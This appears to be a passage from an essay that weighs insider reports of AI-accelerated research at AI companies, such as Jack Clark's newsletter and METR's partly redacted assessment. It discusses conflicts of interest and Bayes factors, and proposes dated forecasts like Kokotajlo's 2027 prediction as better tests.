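The best evidence about automated AI research comes from inside a few companies. Outsiders can't check much of it, including the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted. Advocates and companies are also less separate than they used to be. By August 2025, Karnofsky was helping to design Anthropic's safety policy, according to Clearer Thinking.

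*Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) is a good example of insider testimony. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about "living through the singularity" and described how AI was changing his own life and his company. He sees things that outsiders can't, but he also has a financial interest in AI being important. He is also prone to the bias MacAskill warned about, since events at work are bound to seem more important than distant ones.

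Fast progress impresses investors, but it also invites regulation and brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, so companies also have reasons not to exaggerate it. Independent evaluators have reputations to protect. These are reasons to believe the reports are broadly accurate, but the reports are still not strong enough evidence for this claim. If a company had a one in three chance of reporting a large speed-up when its research was not on course for an explosion, the report would have a Bayes factor of at most 3. Ten reports based on the same company's data would add little more, because they would share the same errors.

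Outsiders can test some of the evidence. Anyone can try a released model, and a computer can check an AI's proof. But these tests measure what AI can do, and the argument depends on whether progress inside the companies keeps accelerating.

Dated forecasts, such as Kokotajlo's for 2027, are a better test of that. If outside evaluators confirm full automation by the end of 2027 and progress then becomes several times faster, sceptics will find it hard to dismiss the evidence as company bias. If people are still doing most of the research in 2030, we should trust the model less, even if its advocates can explain the delay.
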